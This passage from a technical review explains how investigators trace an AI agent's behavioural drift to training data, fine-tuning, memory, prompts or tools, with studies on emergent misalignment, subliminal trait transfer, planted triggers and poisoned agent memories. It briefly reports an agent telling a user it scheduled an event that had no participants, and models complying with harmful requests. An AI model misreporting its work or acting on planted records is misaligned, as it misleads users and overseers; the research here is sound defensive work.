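They computed the query gradient from ten answers to each question, giving misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs. Features common to all the answers, such as being written in English, therefore largely cancelled out. For each removal, they trained 12 models with different starting values and data orders.

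| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential, by influence function | about 40% |
| Least influential, by influence function | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by a safety classifier | about 47% |

Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, ranked by influence. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points lower, so the ranking clearly contains information about what causes the behaviour. But removing the most influential fifth of the data still left a misaligned model, because the remaining examples taught much the same thing. In a case like this, an investigator can identify the dataset responsible and show that some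 examples matter more than others, but no short list of examples accounts for the change.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Qwen model. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced a trait labelled "evil", and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixed dataset.

Detecting harmful text is a different task from finding influential text. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while the influence scores reached 0.917. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier. High accuracy at finding planted bad examples is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the examples that most affect the model's behaviour.

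Removing influential data also reduced misalignment in all ten other models tested, which came from the Qwen and Llama families, but a ranking worked best on the model used to compute it. An investigator who computes scores on a smaller, more convenient model will get a less effective ranking.

### Averages that hide the relevant words

Published comparisons of attribution methods often conflict, partly because their datasets differ in many ways. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark that changes one property at a time. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so only the documents about a fact could have taught it. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared among a method's N highest-ranked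 documents.

As the number of documents repeating each fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a standard search formula that compares words and uses no gradients, did well throughout because the questions and the relevant documents shared distinctive names.

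Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' failure to two routine choices, one of which is averaging token scores over a whole document. A few tokens usually contain the evidence, and hundreds of others dilute their scores. The remedy is to average only the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top ten.

The other choice is the loss. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the usual loss is −log p. They propose −log[p / (1 − p)] instead, which they call negative log-odds. The derivatives with respect to p are −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)], so

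usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the usual loss produces a gradient one-hundredth the size of the one from the new loss. A trained model is often most confident about the words it learned from a document, so the usual loss can hide the evidence an investigator wants. In one difficult setting, the plain dot product scored 0.01 with the usual choices, 0.30 with the top ten tokens, 0.35 with the new loss and 1.00 with both changes.

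They then ran a removal test on an existing benchmark of factual questions. The table shows the model's average fall in accuracy over eight runs after they removed the largest number of top-ranked documents and retrained it. A larger fall means a better ranking.

| Method | Usual version | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| TRAK (new loss only) | 8% | 40% |
| Dot product | 7% | 23% |

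EK-FAC was the best of these methods before and after the changes. Most of the improvement came from the new loss. Restricting the scores to the top ten tokens made the fall at most six points larger or smaller.

These results are for single-token answers, which suit tracing individual facts better than tracing behaviour. The booking agent's drift is that it no longer asks a question, so no word in the training data corresponds to it. An investigator would have to trace the payment request the agent makes instead, and it is unknown whether the same improvements would carry over.

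### Comparing activations

An investigator can also match training data to behaviour using the model's activations, which are much smaller than its gradients and often easier to interpret. Li and colleagues use representation gradients, which describe how the activations at one layer would have to change to make a response more likely. For each example, they join the activation at the last token of the prompt and the representation gradient at the first token of the response into one vector. They rank training examples by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for the unwanted response.

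They tested the method by planting 250 harmful examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000. In all three models, at least 98% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for LESS, the best of the gradient methods. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, the method took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 for LESS.

This shows that the method finds planted examples, but not that it finds influential ones. Half of each comparison describes the prompt, so a harmful prompt will match other harmful prompts whether or not training on them changed the model. In another test, the planted examples all began with the trigger "TY", so a text search would also have found them. A removal test would show how much the extra information adds.

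In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran removal tests on a change between two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2. Between those checkpoints, its developers had used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers to a prompt. Twenty language models wrote the answers for the 378,341 pairs, and GPT-4o graded them.

Xiao and Aranguri searched for changes without choosing a behaviour in advance. They grouped test prompts by which training pairs resembled the change in the model's answers. In one group, they found that the later checkpoint sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but still refused without it. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it resembles real drift more closely than most test cases do.

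To find the source, they computed two vectors. If ā(answer) is the earlier checkpoint's average activation while it reads an answer, then

behaviour change = ā(later checkpoint's answer) − ā(earlier checkpoint's answer)

training pair = ā(preferred answer) − ā(rejected answer).

The earlier checkpoint processes all four answers, so the vectors are directly comparable. The behaviour-change vector was averaged over 150 prompts, and the training pairs were ranked by cosine similarity to this average. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, because the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

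They then either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated the preference training. The table shows the share of harmful responses afterwards. With the original data, the share was 7.6%.

| Training pairs changed | Random | LESS | Behaviour-change vector | Toxicity rated by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 removed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
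| 12,000 removed | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 removed | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 3,000 switched | 7.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 12,000 switched | 5.2% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| 30,000 switched | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

With 30,000 pairs changed, the new method lowered the rate more than the other three rankings did, by 63% when the pairs were removed and 78% when they were switched. It was also the cheapest, at about $30 to rank the data, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. But LESS and the judge did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed. Switching 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate, to 5.0%, so only part of the 78% reduction came from the method's choice of pairs.

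Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The published intervals reflect variation between test prompts, not between training runs, and random removal alone gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%. The toxicity judge's success suggests that much of the cause was visible in the text.

Grouping the pairs by origin worked even better. Four of the twenty source models had written an unusually large share of the top-ranked preferred answers. Removing every pair from those four reduced harmful responses to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant of the method that kept the 150 behaviour vectors separate. A provider that records where its training data came from can test whole sources this way, with far fewer runs than testing single examples would take.

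### A behaviour planted during reinforcement learning

Providers also change models through reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data. It writes several responses, called rollouts, to a prompt, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) releases BehaviorTrace, a test of whether attribution methods can identify which rollouts a model learned a behaviour from.

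Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model first learned from ten supervised examples to associate the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then ran for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 steps, half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus were the known cause that each method had to find.

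An earlier, closely matched experiment is evidence that these rollouts caused the behaviour. Removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers). Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. That experiment applied the bonus throughout training, and its runs came before Nautiyal's checks that every run had started afresh.

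In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked all the rollouts and measured what share of the top-ranked ones had received the bonus. One ranking was a control that used only the size of each gradient and contained no information about the behaviour.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
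| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Highest possible score | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The control, gradient size alone, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best of the three attribution methods on two of the three seeds. Without this control, the attribution methods would look successful, because they scored more than four times chance.

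The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why. It compares each rollout's reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four rollouts earn 8, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, and the model learns from the difference. If all four earn the same reward, none of them affects the weights. The planted bonus created differences within groups, so the steps that contained it tended to have larger gradients. Gradient size identified steps in which the model learned something, whether or not it was related to the bonus.

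The methods also could not tell rollouts apart within a step, because Nautiyal had recorded only one gradient per step. Among the early steps in which the model learned anything, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout, but ranking by fluency, meaning the probability the model assigned to each response, matched or beat every gradient method. By the checkpoint used, 82–93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, and the best method that used the gradient's direction had 0.669.

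After a statistical correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed.

| AUC after the correction | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Nautiyal specified in advance that the direction must beat both chance and gradient size, but it did not clearly do so on any seed. Even a new set of responses from the same seed 1 model lowered the direction's AUC from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. A study with one seed and one set of responses could therefore have reported either success or failure.

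One result did hold on all three seeds. The gradient of the QZXBT token alone partly aligned with the target gradient (cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30). They aligned only when Nautiyal built the target from real responses containing the token. When the target simply placed QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Like the work by Yu and colleagues, this suggests scoring the relevant tokens rather than whole responses.

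The experiment also shows how ordinary faults can invalidate an attribution. An early version of the software saved only the first 65,536 values of each gradient, which covered about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary. The trigger was not among them, so no method could have found it. The training logs stored codes computed from the rollouts instead of the rollouts' text, so Nautiyal had to analyse newly generated responses. A provider that wants to trace drift later should store the text of its rollouts.

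BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word that a text search would find immediately, so it is too narrow to show that attribution fails throughout reinforcement learning. It does show that a claim of successful attribution should include a ranking by gradient size, a comparison with fluency and several training runs.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

When the cause is visible in the text, a search or an LLM judge can often find it. Subliminal learning removes that option. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

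1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It now says "cat" more often than before.

Someone who searched the student's training data for cats would find only numbers. Similarly, if a provider trained the booking model on code or sums written by an impatient older version, a search of that data for signs of impatience might find nothing.

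Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen when the two models start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ. If J describes how the outputs change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. A small training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The movement in the teacher's direction is

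δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, including the part of the difference that produces the trait. A student that started from different weights has no such guarantee, so an investigator should look first at data written by the same model or a close relative.

The effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at middle LoRA adapter sizes and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. At one adapter size, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13% when the prompt was empty, close to the original model's 9%. A drift test that omitted the agent's usual system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

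*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found the effect only with low-rank training such as LoRA. It attributes the effect mainly to the student learning a direction in its activations that reproduces the teacher's bias. These findings make subliminal learning less likely to explain drift after a provider's full retraining than after a small fine-tune. It remains possible in hosted models, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

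Gradient methods do not depend on what the text is about, so they might still find the source. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on three models, with three animals per model, in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They ranked the number data, trained new students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths, and compared how often those students named the target animal. A score of 1 means the gap between the two students was as large as the effect of training on the full dataset.

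EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods. When it scored individual tokens, its results ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 across the nine combinations. Training a Qwen model on the 10% of tokens ranked highest produced the full effect for a preference for dogs. The ranking worked much less well for elephants in the same model, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When EK-FAC scored whole lists of numbers, three of the nine results were indistinguishable from zero. Methods based on cosine similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

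The most effective token-level approach used divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Finding them requires building those other teachers, which requires some idea of the trait, and an investigator of unexplained drift may not have one.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose STIFLE, a method that works without knowledge of the trait. It uses several datasets that one teacher model generated for different tasks. The investigator fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each dataset and records the change in its weights. A trait present in all the datasets should appear in each change to about the same degree, while task-specific skills should vary.

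If Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S describes how the changes vary and covary between datasets, the estimated trait direction is

S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one.

Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67, and the two sets of numbers are uncorrelated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance. The results are 50 and 0.56, so the combined direction points almost entirely towards the trait.

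To identify the trait, the investigator exaggerates the change along this direction and reads what the model writes. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, large changes along the direction made the model mention the hidden favourite animal in answers to unrelated prompts. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so the investigator has to check that exaggerating that direction changes the model's behaviour. It also assumes that the trait doesn't help with the training tasks. That assumption might be wrong for the booking agent's haste, if the tasks rewarded quick answers. The method identifies a trait common to one teacher's data, but not the particular examples that carried it.

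The origin of the data is more useful than its content to an investigator who suspects this kind of transfer. A provider that recorded which model generated each dataset can remove all the data from one teacher, retrain several times and check whether the agent resumes asking the confirmation question. If it does, that teacher's data contributed to the change, even if every file looks harmless.

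## Tracing a change to memory, prompts and tools

If the weights have not changed, the investigator has to look for the cause elsewhere, such as in the memory, system prompt or tools. The travel company controls these parts of the booking agent, so it can restore an earlier version of one, rerun the agent and see whether the old behaviour returns.

### Swapping one component at a time

The simplest experiment starts with two complete configurations, here those of March and June, that behave differently on the same requests:

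1. Run both configurations again to confirm that the difference is still there.
2. In the June configuration, replace one component (the model, system prompt, memory or tools) with its March version.
3. Give the agent the same requests, with enough runs to detect a change of the size that matters.
4. Put the June component back and repeat with the next one.
5. Work in the other direction, starting from the March configuration and adding one June component at a time.

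Suppose the agent asks for confirmation in 90% of cases in March and 40% in June. If restoring the March memory in the June agent brings the rate back to 90%, and adding the June memory to the March agent lowers it to 40%, the memory accounts for the change.

The two directions can give different results because components interact. Suppose a new line in the prompt tells the agent to follow stored preferences, and the new memory contains the preference "Customer dislikes being asked twice". Restoring either the old prompt or the old memory would make the agent ask the question again, so either change could look like the whole cause. Adding only the new line or only the new memory to the March agent would have no effect, which would suggest that neither change was responsible.

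Testing every combination of four components takes 2⁴ = 16 configurations, or 3,136 runs at 196 runs each. Single swaps in both directions take 1,960 runs across ten configurations, including the two complete ones, so it makes sense to start with single swaps and test combinations only if the results conflict.

### A tool change that made good memories harmful

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured an interaction between memory and tools. They built small calendar, task and mail services, each with two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, the field for an event's participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". After an agent completed a task on one version, they switched the service to the other version without notice and gave the agent a similar task. The agent often reused the old field name, even when the current tool definition listed the new one.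 The service accepted the request and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

The table shows how often six models succeeded when the documentation was incomplete. For example, it gave priorities as 1 to 4 without explaining which was highest.

| | Tool unchanged | Tool changed silently |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier task | 63% | 63% |
| Earlier task in the conversation | 100% | 23% |

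An agent with no earlier task has no old version to remember, so the same figure applies in both columns. Restoring the old tool would return success to 100%, while clearing the memory would raise it from 23% to 63%, so an investigator who tried only one of these might blame only the tool or only the memory. The failure needs both the old memory and the new tool. The stored text was correct when the agent acquired it and never changed, so comparing the memory before and after the tool change would show no difference.

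The problem also appeared when the experience was in memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts. In these forms, out-of-date experience lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid experience. When the experience was in the conversation itself, the drop was 53 points.

The effect of an instruction depended on its position. With complete documentation, 46% of agents with out-of-date experience succeeded. Telling them to check the documentation raised this to 99% when the instruction was in the request, but lowered it to 29% when it was in the system prompt. An investigator who restores an old instruction should therefore put it back in the same place.

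The investigator should also use the agent's real memory rather than a reconstruction. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied the check, and measured harm fell from 54 points to 11. Their services were synthetic and changed only one detail at a time, so the experiment does not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

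### Restoring a prompt without restoring the conduct

A swap that only partly restores the old behaviour is harder to interpret. In Tallam's layered mutability experiment, restoring an agent's original self-description reversed only about a third of its shift towards quick, decisive answers. Tallam attributes the rest to memories the agent formed under the edited description.

The user preferences stored in the agent's memory might be a simpler explanation for its style. While accumulating memories, the agent repeatedly met preferences that rewarded speed and confidence, and these might have produced the same style even if nobody had edited the self-description. Separating the two explanations would have required an agent that collected the same memories under the original description.

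Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the memory held 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. The table shows how far the agent's answers moved from those of the original agent, measured with embeddings.

| Configuration | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited self-description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited self-description and memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
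| Original self-description and memory | 0.149 | 0.145 |

With the original description restored, the unrelated memory changed the answers about as much as the edit had. Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the context might have this effect. Run-to-run variation may also contribute, but the pilot did not measure it. It compared the original agent's answers only with themselves, which always gives a distance of zero.

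Clearing the memory as well would restore the model's original input exactly, so it could not show whether the memory's content mattered or just its presence. Tallam plans a follow-up that replaces the memory with neutral text of the same length, which would be more informative.

### What a provenance log can show

If the swaps suggest that the memory caused the change, the next step is to find out which records could be responsible. A provenance log lists what the agent read at each step, including retrieved records and tool results, and where each item came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. For example, a false record can cause an action without justifying it.

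If the log shows that the June agent read five records before it paid, any or none of them may have affected the payment. A record missing from a complete log cannot have affected the payment directly, because the agent never read it. It could still have had an indirect effect if the agent had earlier summarised it into another record, so the log should include the sources of each record.

Knowing that an agent read a record also doesn't tell us whether the record helped or did harm. Xu and colleagues found that agents referred to their earlier task about as often when it was out of date as when it was still valid.

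Counting which records appear before the behaviour can also mislead. If a prompt line about returning customers caused the missing confirmations, those customers' stored preferences would still show up in the count.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a similar problem in a public safety benchmark. In 84.9% of the runs where harmful content led to an unsafe action, the content had arrived in a response from a service. But 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified delivered harmful content that way, so the 84.9% mostly reflects the benchmark's design.

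### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay tests whether a record mattered. The investigator restores the agent's state just before the payment, neutralises one record, lets the agent continue and compares the result with continuations from the unaltered state. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines the effect of an item e as

effect of e = U(original run) − U(run with e neutralised),

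where U is any measure of the result. For the booking agent, U could be 1 if it pays without asking and 0 if it asks.

One pair of runs proves little, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Testing five records with ten repeats takes 5 × 10 = 50 altered runs, plus 10 unaltered runs that all five comparisons share. If the agent pays without asking in 9 of the 10 unaltered runs and in 2 of the 10 runs with one record neutralised, the estimated effect of that record is 70 percentage points. Ten runs on each side are enough to reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly 50 percentage points from a starting rate of 90%. Sharing the unaltered runs saves 40 runs, but if the agent pays without asking unusually often in those runs, all five records will look influential.

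If the investigator neutralises a record by deleting it, the retrieval software may fill the gap with another record. Replacing it with neutral text of the same length, in the same position, avoids this. Altering an irrelevant record in the same way provides a control.

Replay measures only what happens after the restored point. If the record had already led the agent to choose a fare that expires in two minutes, neutralising the record just before payment would leave that time pressure in place. To measure such effects, the investigator has to restart from a point before the agent first read the record.

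Restoring the state can also fail without any visible sign. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random. The restored copies contained identical data and behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved data omitted the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

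Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed this error, so at least one comparison must be with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final outcome never changed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. They note that exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. Investigators then have to compare rates over repeated runs.

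### Why a replay needs a placebo

Restarting a run can change its outcome even if the investigator alters nothing. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this in *ReplayRCA*. They replace one action in a failed run, let the agent continue five times, and calculate the success rate. From this they subtract the success rate of a placebo, which is five continuations that begin with the agent's original action.

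The placebo matters because some failed runs succeed when restarted with the original action. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failed runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. Of these runs, 16 succeeded in at least two of five restarts with the original action.

An investigator who makes enough attempts without a placebo will find a false cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If the agent would succeed in 20% of restarts anyway, five replacements with no effect would produce at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

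A successful correction does not necessarily identify the original cause. If the booking agent pays without asking for confirmation, replacing the payment with a confirmation question would repair the run, whatever made the agent skip the question.

### Two records that each suffice

Like removing one training example at a time, removing one record at a time can fail because another record may have the same effect. Suppose the memory contains "Customer dislikes being asked twice" and "Skip confirmations on repeat trips". The table shows whether the agent pays without asking, first if either record is enough to cause this and then if both are needed.

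| Records present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Only one | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

If either record alone is enough to cause the change, removing just one has no measured effect, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that memory is not responsible. If both are needed, removing either one brings the question back, so each appears to account for the whole effect.

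The Shapley value handles both cases by averaging a record's effect over every order in which the records could be added. If v is the rate of paying without asking, the value for record A is

φ(A) = ½ · [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(A and B) − v(B)].

If either record is enough, this gives ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½. If both are needed, it gives ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½. Because the credit is split equally in both cases, the company cannot tell from this number alone whether it must remove one record or two. The investigator needs the separate results for each combination to determine that.

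*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the steps of a run. In a synthetic test where two steps interacted, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step almost nothing. The sum was very close to the correct total of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, where the right answer was known.

Testing every combination of five records takes 32 conditions, or 320 runs with ten repeats of each. Neutralising all five and then restoring them one at a time takes 60 runs. If either of two records is enough to cause the behaviour, restoring either one will bring it back. This test misses records that work only together, but removing records one at a time would catch those. Doing both tests takes 120 runs.

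### Predicting a record's effect before the agent acts

Replay is too slow to use while a customer waits, so *DriftGuard* runs the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results. It is designed for records that mislead an agent, including those planted by an attacker.

For each retrieved record, a language model removes any suspect instruction and keeps the harmless facts. The agent then continues from the same saved state with the original record and with the edited one. Four yes-or-no results make up the memory drift score:

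- Action change: the agent's next action uses a different tool, different inputs or a different order of calls.
- Attack removal: an attack that succeeded with the original record now fails.
- Violation removal: a policy violation no longer occurs.
- Task recovery: a task that failed now succeeds.

The researchers ran three pairs of continuations for each record and took the majority result. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the four results from the request, the steps so far and the retrieved records, all of which are available before the action. If the highest of the four predicted probabilities passes a threshold, the software edits the record before the agent uses it.

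The table shows the results on three benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The last two columns are for a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless records, and the share of correct flags can be calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Records that cause drift | AUC | Harmful records caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.94 | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.94 | 73% | 46% |
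| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.83 | 55% | 19% |

Claude Opus 5, given worked examples, caught 53%, 56% and 40% of the harmful records at the same false-alarm rate. *DriftGuard* does better, but about four in five of its flags on MPBench would be wrong because harmful records are rare. Wrong flags may do limited harm, since the software edits records instead of deleting them. In tests of the complete system, attacks succeeded 3–6% of the time, compared with 20–77% without a defence, and agents completed more of their tasks.

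The system added 1.52 seconds per task, while direct replay was about 20 times slower. The system predicted a record's effect less accurately from the record's text alone. When the researchers withheld the agent's steps so far, the AUC on AgentPoison fell from 0.94 to 0.86.

Some of the measured action changes may be ordinary variation between runs. If two unaltered runs chose different actions 30% of the time, a majority vote over three pairs would show a change for 22% of the records that had no effect. The researchers reduce this risk by giving both runs the same random seed, but exact matching may not be possible with a hosted model.

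*DriftGuard* also edits one record at a time during training, so it can miss two records when either alone is enough to cause the change. The researchers tested it only on misleading or planted records, so the experiments do not show whether it would flag a true statement that a customer made in good faith, as "Customer dislikes being asked twice" may be.

Speed matters less once drift has happened. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from known harmful events and replays each one to measure the influence of the records the agent retrieved. It combines these results with a score for how poorly each record fits the rest of the memory, then ranks the records for removal. The method cannot prevent the first harmful action, but it measures a record's effect directly instead of predicting it. The replay results are stronger evidence than the score for poor fit, since an unusual record may have no influence.

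### From a step to a sentence

A single record or tool result can contain many sentences. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, narrow the search from steps to sentences, using token probabilities instead of new runs. They reveal the history to the model one item at a time and calculate how much each item raises the probability of the recorded action:

gain of item i = log p(action | items 1 to i) − log p(action | items 1 to i − 1).

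For example, if a retrieved memory raises the probability of a refund from 2% to 40%, its gain is log 20, or about 3.0.

They then examine the sentences within the items that had the largest gains. For each sentence, they calculate how much the log probability falls without it and how well the sentence supports the action by itself:

drop = log p(full history) − log p(history without the sentence)

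hold = log p(sentence alone) − log p(full history).

They score the sentence by adding the two. The term for the full history cancels out, which leaves

score = log p(sentence alone) − log p(history without the sentence).

This score can rank relevant sentences above irrelevant ones even when the relevant ones are redundant. Suppose the action has a probability of 80% when the context includes either or both of two relevant sentences, and 1% when it includes only an irrelevant one. Removing any one of the three leaves the probability at 80%, so the drop is zero for all of them. The full score is 0 for each relevant sentence and −4.4 for the irrelevant one.

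The search for influential items does not have this protection. If one record has already made the action likely, a later record with the same effect will show almost no gain. The agent's own reasoning just before the action may also score highly, even if it only repeats a decision that came from a memory.

In one example, a customer asked about a delayed parcel and the agent issued a refund. The method traced the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that had received high ratings. Qian and colleagues constructed all eight of their test cases and ran them on one model, Llama-3.1-70B. The cases show that the method can find a plausible source but not how often it finds the right one. An investigator could test the result by removing the top-ranked sentence and replaying the run.

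### Diagnosing failures by reading transcripts

The approach that takes the least compute is to have a language model read the transcript and name a cause, without rerunning anything. Galeone and colleagues used an automated analyser to do this for 20 failed attempts by their finance agent. A table of rules, fixed in advance, then assigned each failure to the part of the system whose owner should fix it. It assigned 13 failures to the instructions, 3 to the tools, 4 to the model and none to the data.

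Four other language models read the same transcripts without seeing the diagnosis. They named the same fault as the analyser in 75 of 80 comparisons, but placed it within five events of where the analyser had placed it in only 45 of 80. They also agreed with one another more often about the fault (112 of 120) than about its location (84 of 120). Similarly, Shah reports that on one standard benchmark, the best LLM judges identify the decisive step in only about 14% of cases.

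The table of rules assigns each mistake to whoever could fix it, so the assigned owner does not show what caused the mistake. When the four readers judged for themselves which part was at fault, they chose the model in 66 of 80 cases and the instructions only once.

In one run, for example, the agent read a company's 2024 annual report even though the 2025 report was in the same search results. The model made a poor choice, but under the rules this counts as an instruction problem, because a line telling the agent to check the year might prevent it. A retrieval failure counts as a data problem only if the information could not have reached the model, so the zero for data does not show that retrieval always worked.

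The analyser also reported that correcting one decision would fix every later figure in an answer. But in a repeat run, the agent made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks.

To show that missing instructions caused a failure, an investigator has to compare repeated runs with and without them. Galeone and colleagues came close to such a test when they tried to lower the agent's costs. Advice to combine questions about a document into one request saved almost nothing when they put it in a tool description, but the same advice cut the cost by 16% in the system prompt. They conclude that the location mattered, not the wording. But each figure comes from a single run, and the cost had once fallen by 17% between two runs of the unchanged agent, so the saving could be due to chance.

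## Finding which individual facts changed

Tracing a change to the weights, the training data or the memory may not reveal which individual statement is involved. "Fact-level" can refer to three tasks that each need different evidence.

| Task | Possible finding for the booking agent | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find which answers the weights no longer give | The model no longer knows that a certain fare is non-refundable | Both versions of the model and many questions |
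| Find which document taught the model a fact | A web page listing an airline's fare rules | The training data and usually the weights |
| Find which stored statement the agent acted on | "Customer dislikes being asked twice" | The memory, a log of what the agent read, and replays |

Success at one task does not imply success at the others. A model can forget a fact while the document it learned the fact from is still in the training data, and an agent can act on a stored statement that contradicts the information in its model's weights.

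### Comparing answers question by question

Developers usually measure lost knowledge by comparing average scores before and after training. An average can hide large losses because gains on other questions offset them, even though learning one airline's refund rules does not make up for forgetting another's. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the answers to each question. It counts a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

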